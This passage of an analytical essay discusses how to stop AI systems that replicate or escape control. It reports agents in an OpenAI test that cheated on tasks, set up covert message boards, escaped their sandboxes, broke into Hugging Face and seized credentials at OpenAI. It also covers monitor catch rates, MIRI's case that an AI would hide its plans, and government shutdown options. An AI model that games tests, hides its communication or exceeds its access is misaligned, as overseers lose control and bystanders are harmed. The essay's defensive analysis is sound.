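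The leading developers have meanwhile given autonomous replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger a stricter level of protection. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require the stricter level, and that the 2026 version removed it from the triggers for that level altogether. In 2025, OpenAI moved it from the risks that can delay a model's release to a list of research topics.

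A developer may reasonably care more about whether a model can design a weapon, since replication does no damage by itself. But if the developer misjudges the other dangers, it can still correct the mistake by withdrawing the model, provided the model has not copied itself beyond the developer's servers. Anthropic also removed the trigger in the same year that its model reached 81 per cent in Palisade's test.

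### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation he took part in, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

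Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat and found that a server meant to supply them with software could also carry messages between sandboxes. They later used the same server to reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production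 machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check their method and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

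The agents' written reasoning gives little sign that they were trying to survive. Some volunteered to wreck their own test runs so that others could learn from the result, and a few took on recruiting agents that had little computing budget left. This differs from the shutdown tests described in the first section, where models resisted more when told they would never run again. The agents somewhat resemble the twins in Arbel and colleagues' example, who care only that one of them succeeds, although many of the agents had different tasks.

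OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not question the main model. They had too many long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them.

### How long it took to stop the agents

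People noticed parts of this activity several times before anybody understood it.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
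| 5 July | The software server had failed, and an intruder had administrator access | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It cut off the intruder, without knowing who it was |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | It told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |
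| 23–29 July | OpenAI found one more running checkpoint after the main shutdown | It shut down all work with that family of models |

OpenAI could have ended the episode much earlier, because the agents depended on its machines and its staff could stop a test at any time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. On 27 June the staff on call correctly identified the test causing the trouble but advised that there was no need to stop it. As in Bavaria in 1924, the people in charge had the means of removal but did not think the danger justified using them.

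Hugging Face detected the attack with AI-based monitoring, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company still did not know on 16 July which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial model or an open-weight one running on somebody's own chips. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because the material looked dangerous, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

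Hugging Face's defence protected its systems but did not disable the agents. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut out the intruder, agents at OpenAI were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a computing cluster between that day's alert and the order to stop the tests.

It is also unclear to what extent Hugging Face's defenders ended the attack on their systems. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, many of them at the same moment. The researchers do not know why. When an agent's run ends, it stops acting on every outside machine it has broken into. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, partly because the remaining agents had learned little about the scorer.

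Stopping particular agents did not remove what they had left behind. OpenAI closed the agents' old message board when it rebuilt the server in early July, but within three days agents had created a new one. OpenAI explains that the research model had been in training while the first board was open, and that training had rewarded such improvised communication, so the habit was by then in the model's weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access. They could continue the earlier agents' work without being copies of them.

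OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff also received alerts in June. A more useful change may be the new rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once.

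### Acting remotely and living remotely

An AI agent acts remotely when it sends commands to another machine while the model keeps running on its original hardware. It lives remotely when its weights are on the other machine and the model runs there. If a general directs an invasion from his own capital, the police there can end his command by arresting him, but they can't do so if he has moved abroad.

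The Palisade experiment produced copies that ran on other machines, so switching off the first computer would not have stopped the other three. In the Hugging Face case, the activity OpenAI describes was remote. The model ran on OpenAI's chips, while the compromised machines ran a short program that checked for its commands every five seconds and sent back the results. To Hugging Face, the attack seemed to come from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes whose command channel kept moving between public services, but OpenAI was running every agent and could stop them all.

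It is not certain that all the weights stayed inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI reports that after the attack it moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Its technical report describes no attempt to copy the weights out, but it also does not state that every copy stayed inside. The METR and Redwood researchers did not examine how far the compromise went. The agents had internet access for days and took large files from Hugging Face, so they could plausibly have copied the weights out, although their aim of passing a test gave them no obvious reason to do so.

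OpenAI could therefore stop all the agents known to have taken part by shutting them down on its own servers. It has not published whether anyone took a copy of the model. If someone did, the model could still be run elsewhere, and stopping the tests ended this attack but did not rule out another.

Other known incidents were smaller. Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found real vulnerabilities and got out of a sandbox, but did not transfer weights or make copies. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed further cases of agents leaving their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has also documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

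Palisade's agents could install a working model on a new machine, but they met no defences on the way. The Hugging Face intrusion partly fills this gap, the largest in Palisade's experiment, because OpenAI's agents got past the defences of a real company. They needed days, hundreds of participants and credentials that people had carelessly left on the internet. None of these sources describes an agent that has both broken through real defences and installed a working model outside a test. However, the two abilities need not belong to the same model, because an agent that can break into a well-equipped server could download an open-weight model there instead of copying its own weights.

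## Proposals for stopping an AI spread across many machines

If AI agents installed working copies of a model on thousands of machines around the world, no company could stop them by shutting down its own servers. Governments would have to find every copy or disable something that all the copies needed. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments on security, published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The paper considers three ways to stop such an AI: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to attack it.

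Vermeer chose measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. He leaves out smaller steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. His conclusions therefore apply to last resorts and offer little guidance on what governments could do earlier.

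### An electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer asks whether electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the ground could destroy the computers running a rogue AI. Such a pulse causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, 400 km above the Pacific, put out some of the streetlights in Honolulu, roughly 1,400 km away.

The first and fastest part of the pulse does the most damage to electronics. At its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long and could ruin small components attached to it. But buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows reduces it to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts across the same wire. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, so the pulse could leave the AI's chips working while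 destroying less protected equipment nearby.

A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would be near full strength over only about 100,000, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would take 50 to 100 explosions. For a tenth of the world's land, the number is

(0.1 × 150,000,000 km²) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

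The military would also have to wait an unknown time between explosions for the atmosphere to recover. It would need far fewer weapons to hit a list of known data centres. But if officials knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut off the electricity instead.

A slower part of the pulse can damage power lines and transformers. Cutting off power this way might be the surest way to hurt the AI, but hospitals and water pumps need electricity too. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

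Vermeer says the plan makes sense only if the pulse disables enough equipment, the United States has enough suitable weapons, the attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people, and no other country retaliates. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. The third is especially doubtful, because an AI that could restore itself from backups might recover before people had rebuilt their power grid.

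### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating its existing copies, but it would not switch off any of them. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

One proposal is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to take control of all these networks at the same moment, and most of the companies that run them are probably outside the country. Automatic monitoring might also undo the change.

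Another target is the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government might get them all to cooperate. However, many other servers store copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. A program can also use the numerical addresses directly, so disabling the system, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem", could cut off most people while leaving a capable AI connected.

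Governments could also disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks join. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies would still work, and he thinks disconnecting everything is physically impossible in the time available.

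Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, replies that a partial shutdown can still disrupt an AI, though he expects the AI to keep spreading. Slower connections would hinder copying more than coordination, because a model's weights are much larger than a message. The 119-gigabyte model that Palisade's agents installed would take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, but more than a day at ten megabits per second. A short message would arrive almost immediately at either speed.

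Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm to bystanders, since banks, emergency services, traffic control, and power and water systems all use it. The officials who redirected GameOver Zeus affected only the botnet's messages, but an internet shutdown would cut off everyone. It would also hamper the people trying to remove the AI, who would have to coordinate without the internet.

### AI tools sent against the rogue system

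Vermeer's third measure is to release specialised programs that spread from machine to machine. One kind would copy itself everywhere and use up computing power to leave less for the rogue AI. Vermeer calls this "digital vermin", after an idea of his RAND colleague Edward Geist. The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI on each machine and delete it.

Digital vermin would take computing power from a machine's owner as well as from the AI. Vermeer would ideally build in a way to switch the vermin off after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it to disable them. A hunter/killer would do less damage if it worked, but it would need to break into computers and defeat an opponent that adapts, all while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that no program could do this. A hunter/killer restrained enough to be safe might lose to an AI with no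 restraints, but its operators could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

A much simpler version of this has happened before. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install the Microsoft patch that would keep Blaster out. Although Blaster had no way to resist deletion, Welchia generated so much traffic while searching for more computers that it disrupted many of the networks it was meant to protect.

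Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative. He suggests that governments might use the tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The hunting programs would have to run before the shutdown because they need the internet to reach infected machines. He concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

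This conclusion is convincing for the case he set out to examine, a country acting alone and without preparation. He acknowledges that planning in advance with other countries could allow more precise local and national responses.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also used a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency to study how officials might decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, beginning in the spring of 2025. Fifty people took part in all, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

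In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

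In the first half, the players struggled most with not knowing who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a terrorist attack, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the players wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

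The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. They had no list of infrastructure to unplug, so they started from the government's general list of critical sectors.

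Once the players knew that the attackers were AI agents, all four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and thought a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

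Many players said a rogue AI that had spread this far might be almost impossible to stop. This is weak evidence about real AI systems, since the designers chose how far the agents would spread. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis. Players also struggled to identify the attacker, which was realistic, since Hugging Face did not know for about a week whose agents had broken in. A government that retaliated against the wrong country during a delay like that could do more damage than the original attack.

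A government hunting a dangerous leader usually knows whom it wants, even if it can't find him. With a rogue AI, officials may have to choose a response before they know what they are responding to. The more that response harms other countries, the worse a mistake would be.

### RAND's recommendations for preparedness

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report published three months before the account of the exercise, anticipated some of these problems. It found that governments and developers had no shared way of recognising a loss of control. Developers' safety policies did not agree on when to raise the alarm, and none of the parties had set a clear threshold for an emergency response. Models might also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and strangers could modify open models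 without anyone checking the results.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They say governments should track large computing resources, consider making developers report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. They want developers to decide in advance who escalates a warning and how, practise the procedure, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. Somani and colleagues also recommend better protection of model weights and closer coordination between countries.

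OpenAI's handling of its June alert supports the advice on escalation, because staff who had found the problem still needed a rule about when to stop. Companies can write such rules for their own systems, but a government would also have to decide when a company's incident had become a national emergency. Somani and colleagues' summary does not set that threshold.

Some governments have begun to plan for such emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. RAND has since run its exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

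### Harm to bystanders as a measure of a removal tool

An arrest that goes well harms mainly the person arrested. When Peruvian police arrested Guzmán in Lima, they killed nobody and the city's electricity stayed on. Assassination attempts can harm many others. Elser's bomb missed Hitler and killed eight people, and the strikes that killed Khamenei began a war. But the measures Vermeer examines would harm everyone who uses the same infrastructure as the AI, even if they worked perfectly.

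One way to compare removal tools is to ask how much harm a threat must involve before using the tool is worthwhile. Let L be the harm the threat would cause, p the probability that officials have identified it correctly, e the share of the harm that the tool would prevent, and C the harm the tool does to bystanders. Using it does more good than harm if

p × e × L > C

Suppose officials are 50 per cent sure of the threat. An arrest that would prevent 90 per cent of the harm is worthwhile if L is more than about twice C, and C is usually small. An internet shutdown that would prevent only 10 per cent is worthwhile if L is more than 20 times C, and C is vast. Only a threat to civilisation could justify a shutdown, and officials would need strong evidence of the threat, which the exercise suggests they might not have in time. A mistaken arrest is also easier to reverse than a blackout that has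 killed people, because a court can release the prisoner.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, ranks responses by their harm to bystanders. His lowest class includes anything up to disrupting a single data centre. The next includes shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The highest includes shutting down power and industrial production, which he expects would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He would reserve this class for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future, and would require extremely strong evidence. He concedes that officials might not get such evidence quickly.

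A shutdown also keeps doing harm for as long as it lasts. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting it before removing the AI would bring back the original problem. An AI might have hidden pieces of its weights on people's home devices, along with a small program that monitored the news and restarted the model when the shutdown ended. He admits that a model running across such devices would be very slow. A more ordinary danger is that somebody reconnects a data centre that still holds a working copy. Guards also have to keep watching a prisoner, but everyone else can carry on as normal.

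Governments can reduce the harm in advance, for example by stockpiling food and medicine and installing backup power. Gruetzemacher argues that this would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one, and perhaps make an AI less confident that it could win. He may be too optimistic about the politics, since these preparations are expensive, but they would also help in wars, storms and ordinary cyberattacks.

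### Acting before the system has spread

Acting early might avoid much of this harm. A model that has just escaped may still depend on one rented account or a few servers. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet set up anywhere else to run. If defenders close the account or isolate the data centre during that period, they may stop the system with no more harm than an outage for some other customers.

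A company can shut down its own model in every data centre it uses without affecting anyone else's internet connection, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and warns that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet. That warning applies only to copies outside the company's control.

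Companies are already building narrow controls. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft claims this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of an agent that needs those credentials, but blocking them would not stop a copy running on a stranger's computer.

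OpenAI wants its shutdown procedures for severe problems to become fully automatic. Automation is more reasonable for narrow controls than for broad ones, because pausing a test by mistake wastes only a few hours of work. Gruetzemacher also favours automatic "circuit breakers", like those that halt trading when share prices collapse, for accidents that unfold too fast for people to follow. He generally opposes automating nationwide power cuts, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

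Early action requires somebody to notice the problem in time. Axios reports on a test of Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, which used 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The monitors caught eight attacks every time, caught 12 only some of the time, and never caught the other 20. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so they may have been harder to spot than most real misbehaviour. But a model trying to escape would also try to avoid notice, and it might need to succeed only once.

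Better chips might allow narrow measures even after a system had spread. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Officials could then stop an AI by refusing to renew the licences of the chips it was using, without cutting off anyone's electricity or internet connection. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and countries would have to agree to put them in every advanced AI chip. Chips already sold without the mechanism would still work, and an AI that needed only a few chips could run on those.

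## Which conditions of removal hold for an AI system with copies

Nobody could copy a human leader, so the police never needed anything like chip licensing to stop him. Whether his removal lasted depended on who could replace him and who could bring him back.

| Case | What the authorities or defenders removed | What could replace it | How alike the replacement was | Who could undo the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
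| Hitler, 1923–24 | A party leader, for 13 months | Rival Nazis and Ludendorff | Same cause, far less authority | Bavaria's courts, which paroled him |
| Louis-Napoleon, 1840–46 | A claimant to the throne | Other Bonapartes | Same name, less active | The king, or the prisoner by escaping, as he did |
| Chávez, 1992–94 | A coup leader | Fellow officers, who tried again that year | Similar aims, less popular | The president, who dropped the case |
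| Guzmán, 1992–2021 | The founder of Shining Path and many of its leaders | Ramírez Durand, until 1999 | Same cause, less authority | Courts and presidents, none of whom freed him |
| Bolsonaro, 2025 | A former president | Other politicians in his party | Similar aims | Congress, the president or the Supreme Court |
| Yoon, 2025 | A sitting president | An elected liberal rival | Opposed to him | An appeals court or a president |
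| Hitler, 1939 and 1944 | Nobody, because the bombs failed to kill him | Göring, his named heir | Unknown | Nobody, if he had died |
| Maduro, 2026 | A president | His deputy, the same day | Same government, new policy towards Washington | An American court, but only in part |
| Khamenei, 2026 | A supreme leader | His son, eight days later | Same office, similar policy so far | Nobody |
| Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Sality | The operators' control of infected computers | A new command channel | It would have reached the same copies | The operators, if the defenders' blocks had lapsed |
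| Emotet, 2021 | Servers and about a million copies | New servers and new infections | Nearly the same program | The operators, who did so within ten months |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Some public downloads | Private copies | Identical | Anyone with the file |
| Palisade's test, 2026 | A chain of running copies | The published weights | Identical | Anyone with suitable chips |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | All the agents known to have taken part | New runs of the same model | Same weights, without the earlier agents' context | OpenAI, or anyone who had taken a copy |

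Only a few people could free each prisoner, and everyone knew who those people were. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can list all the people who could bring it back. But a copy is dangerous only if somebody uses it, and nobody used the surviving copies of the Conficker worm.

### A successor and a restored copy

Killing an autocrat can change a country because somebody else takes over, which is how Jones and Olken explain their findings. A model restored from a backup has the same abilities and tendencies as the one officials shut down, so the shutdown stops it only until somebody restores it.

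A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let d be the harm that a leader or model does each month, s the harm that its replacement does each month, T the number of months before the replacement starts, and H the number of months under consideration. Then

harm avoided = d × T + (d − s) × (H − T)

Suppose H is 24 months and the replacement starts after one month. If a human successor is half as dangerous as the leader, removal avoids as much harm as the leader would have done in 12.5 months. If the replacement is a restored copy, s equals d, the second term is zero, and removal avoids only one month's harm. To avoid as much harm as in the human case, defenders would have to keep every backup out of use for more than a year.

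A human successor can also be more dangerous than the man he replaces. If he were 50 per cent more dangerous, it would have been better to leave the first man alone. Thornley, the British officer who opposed killing Hitler, feared something like this. A restored model is no more dangerous than the original unless somebody changes it first, for example by training away its refusals.

However, a leader's capacity to act depends on his position as well as his abilities. Delcy Rodríguez took over an army, courts and a treasury from Maduro. A restored model starts with only its weights and whatever its new operator gives it, without the passwords, money, notes and hijacked machines that the earlier copy had collected. Defenders who stop a copy should also destroy these resources, because a later agent could use them. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model regained administrator access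 with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

Defenders can also benefit from identical copies, because they can run one in a closed laboratory to find out how it reacts to being cut off or deceived. British planners could not test their plans on Hitler in this way. What defenders learn from their own copy should apply to the copies outside.

AI models go out of date, much as leaders age. LLaMA was a serious loss for Meta in 2023, but hardly anyone would bother to steal it now. If a government kept a dangerous model out of use for a few years, its defences might catch up. But technical progress also makes it cheaper for somebody else to build a model with the same abilities. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 3,700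 chips three years later, over the same training time. At the fastest, it would take about 28 after two years. Deleting every copy would therefore remove the danger for only a limited time unless governments also restricted training.

### The chance of finding every copy

Suppose that 20 copies of a model are running and that defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average they will miss just one. But the chance that they find all 20 is

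0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 per cent. If there were only one copy, as with a human leader, it would be 95 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 20, defenders would need to find each copy with a probability of about 99.7 per cent.

A second search would probably be less effective than the first. A copy that escaped the first search probably did so for a reason, such as running in a country that won't cooperate, and the same reason would protect it again. It may also have moved or made more copies by then. If the second search were as effective as the first, the chance that a given copy escaped both would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and the chance of finding all 20 would rise to 95 per cent.

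Copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so one discovery may expose them all. The assumption that defenders find each copy independently is too pessimistic in this respect. Defenders broke the Sality botnet through the contact lists that every infected computer kept. Copies of an AI model might send similar network traffic, fall for the same deception or pay for chips through the same account.

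To see the effect, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that defenders discover a weakness that exposes every copy. If they don't, they find each copy with a probability of only 75 per cent. The average chance of finding any one copy is still 95 per cent, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. But the chance of finding all 20 is now

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.80

or 80 per cent instead of 36. The price is a worse result when the method fails, since about five copies would then survive instead of one. That is a good exchange when a single survivor could restart the whole system, and a bad one when the damage grows with the number of copies.

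A weakness that the copies share mainly exposes the ones that are running, so defenders could find every running copy and still miss a backup on a disconnected drive.

Copies that communicate can also warn one another, so defenders who shut down one copy at a time may lose track of the rest. Shutting down every copy on the same day would work better. But a seized machine may hold messages that lead to other copies, as Guzmán's records led to other Shining Path members in Peru.

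### When copies make more copies

Suppose now that the copies are multiplying. In each period, every copy makes b new ones on average, and defenders then remove a share r of the total. If there are N copies at the start, the number at the end is

N × (1 + b) × (1 − r)

This is smaller than N only if

r > b / (1 + b)

To reduce the number of copies, defenders have to remove more than half of them every day if each copy makes one new copy a day, and more than three quarters if each makes three. If 20 copies each make one more a day, removing 60 per cent of all copies daily leaves about two after ten days, while removing 40 per cent leaves more than 120.

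If defenders took about ten days to notice a copy, the typical delay in the estimate that Air and colleagues cite, they would remove about a tenth of the copies each day. The number of copies would then fall only if each one made fewer than one new copy every nine days. Palisade's agents made copies much faster than that, but they did not have to find suitable machines first.

The formula also assumes that b stays the same, but it cannot do so for long, because every new copy uses up a machine that the next one might have used. Even Conficker, which could run on almost any old PC, reached a limit, and copies of a model that needs scarce chips would reach theirs sooner. Defenders can lower that limit without finding any copies, by securing machines that no copy has reached yet.

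Even when the number of copies is falling, the last ones can survive for years, as those of the Conficker computer worm did. Whether a slow decline is acceptable depends on how much harm one remaining copy could do.

### The case that no single point remains

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect people to miss the chance to switch off a dangerous AI. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the most capable AIs run in corporate data centres and earn their owners money, so the owners will be reluctant to turn them off. When AIs in tests planned to steal their own weights, the companies dismissed the incidents, saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. On this account, an AI will escape once it is more capable than its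 developer has prepared for.

The supplement then argues that an AI smarter than any human would have a strong reason to hide its plans until nobody could stop it. By the time its operators noticed anything, it might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. It would know its own weak points better than the defenders did and would have planned for them.

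Engineers try to avoid single points of failure, so they build online services to keep working when a machine breaks or a power supply fails. An AI that escaped into such services would already have much of the redundancy it needed.

The argument is convincing for an AI that plans better than the people watching it and can hide its plans from them. If defenders learn of the escape only afterwards, both r and the chance of finding each copy may be close to zero at first, while the number of copies is growing. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face were much less careful than such an AI would be, and staff still took weeks to understand what was happening.

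The argument is weaker about where the AI would go. Other governments could probably find a rogue state's data centre, since it is a building with a power line, even if they could not reach it without a war. The state would also have its own reasons to control the AI. Smaller copies on stolen computers would be harder to find but usually less capable.

The claim that companies won't turn off their models has mixed support. OpenAI shut down all work with the family of models behind the July attack. But the main model was an internal research prototype with no paying customers, so the shutdown is weak evidence of what a company would do with the product that earns most of its income.

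### The case for hardware, accounts and power

A human conspirator can manage with a room, some food and a few loyal friends. Óscar Ramírez Durand kept fighting in Peru for almost seven years after Guzmán's arrest. A running model needs specialised chips and a steady supply of electricity, and it stops if either fails. Arbel and colleagues call this the "resource constraint thesis". Other writers have treated this need as dangerous because it gives the AI a reason to seize resources. Arbel and colleagues point out that it also gives people leverage over the AI, since "an AI with no compute cannot even run".

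A few companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data do not capture every owner, so the true share may differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now covers an estimated 44 per cent of global capacity at 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026. It had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A site that large would be hard to hide, and its electricity supplier could cut its power.

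A model can also be stopped through the accounts used to rent its hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If OpenAI refused to stop a dangerous model, each supplier could still stop the part that ran on its machines. Whereas Hitler's release needed the approval of one court system, a model needs the continuing consent of several companies for as long as it runs in their data centres.

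Barnett, who also works at MIRI, calls the concentration of the chip supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. He recommends export controls on the machines that make chips, and new chips that work only if they report their location. He would also limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and offer them access over the internet instead, which would keep the chips in large buildings that inspectors can find.

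Cutting off the supply of new chips would limit how far copies could spread, but existing chips keep running for years, so it would not stop an attack this week. As a faster last resort, Barnett suggests that states could power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check. Inspectors can see whether a building full of chips has power, even though nobody can prove that a model's weights are gone. Shutting down the chips would also end the benefits of every harmless model that used them.

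Much of this case depends on percentages, but a dangerous model might need only a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading AI developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing probably happens outside the leading laboratories, which would put the world total above 12 million. The 29 per cent that the five largest owners do not hold would then be at least 3.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to run more than 200,000 copies if each needed 16 chips.

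Most of those chips are probably in other large data centres, such as SpaceX's Colossus 2, where an owner would notice if thousands of them began doing something else. The number in small clusters matters more and is much less certain. Barnett says that chip numbers in smaller countries are growing rapidly, and that smuggled chips may not appear in any records. The share outside the five companies fell from 37 to 29 per cent in less than two years, but if total capacity grew even 2.6 times in that period, the amount outside them roughly doubled.

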